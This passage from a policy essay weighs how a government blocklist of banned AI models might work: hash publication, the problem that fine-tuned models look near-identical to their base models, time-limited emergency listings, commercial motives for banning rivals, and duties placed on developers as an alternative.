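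Publishing only the hashes would avoid much of this harm. People could then check whether their own models were on the list, which the public cannot do with most CSAM hash lists, but they could not identify the other entries. The curator could also publish totals, dates and legal grounds, and authorised auditors could examine the models themselves. An exemption for these auditors is plausible, since the British government announced plans in November 2025 to let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test models for their ability to produce CSAM.

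Deciding what belongs on such a list would also be difficult. Some tools exist only to produce abuse images, but offenders also misuse ordinary image generators. The EPP Group described the EU law as covering "tools used to generate AI child sexual abuse material", which, read literally, includes any general-purpose generator that somebody has misused in this way. Legislators presumably did not intend this, but a curator who had to decide quickly might read the words broadly, and if the list were secret, nobody outside would know.

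A similarity rule would make the problem worse, because fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir note that language models fine-tuned from the same original typically score 0.99 or more on a direct comparison, where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction. If image generators behave the same way, an abuse model fine-tuned from a popular generator would be almost indistinguishable from the original by this measure. A single entry for the abuse model could then also block software that many thousands of artists use.

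Exact hashes are therefore safer for this category, although they would miss altered copies. The curator could privately use a similarity test to find candidates, then have people examine each one before adding its hash to the list. This would be slow and unpleasant, and the examiners might need the same psychological support as hotline analysts.

### Urgent entries and unwelcome rivals

Speed is the best argument for keeping some entries confidential. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, emphasises that nobody can recall a model after its release and users can bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning it. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee also cited public reports of attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September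 and October 2026, in which the attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

If officials found that a new model could break into hospital networks, waiting for a hearing before listing it could be disastrous. Explaining the decision could also be dangerous, because the evidence might describe a weakness that the hospitals had not yet fixed. Listing the model quickly might give hospitals time to repair their networks, but it would not stop anyone who had already used the model or who ran it on a computer without the scanner.

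Most of this argument supports keeping the reason secret, not the entry. A curator could immediately publish the name, hash and date, and give the evidence to a judge. The entry would lapse after, say, 30 days unless the curator published a fuller reason or persuaded the judge to extend the deadline. The June order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so a month would not be absurdly short for a government. A month's ban could still ruin the company, and the law might have to provide compensation for mistakes.

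Critics could fairly reply that emergency powers tend to outlast their emergencies, and that governments have commercial reasons to use this one. The House Homeland Security Committee discussed competition alongside security. It found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Both concerns are legitimate subjects for Congress. But if the same officials kept a secret list, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had added a cheap Chinese model because it was dangerous or because it competed with American ones.

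AI companies might have similar motives. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic accused others of trying to copy its Claude models' abilities on an industrial scale by collecting the models' answers, a practice called distillation. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this to American models. The accusations may well be right, but testing a model's weights could not confirm them. If copying became a ground for listing a model, the main evidence might be the accuser's own server records, and the accuser would benefit from the ban. A company that sells competing models should therefore not act as a curator, though it could submit evidence to one.

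Not all large companies want such bans. An article in Tech Policy Press describes an industry campaign against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. The writer agreed that banning open models would be "a terrible idea" but thought their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce the risks. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) likewise argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

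Unlike a device list, duties on developers can make a model safer before anyone downloads it, and they don't require a scanner on anybody's computer. They work less well if the developer is anonymous or beyond a government's reach. Those developers are also the least likely to appeal if their model is listed, so the people who download and adapt it would need their own right to appeal.
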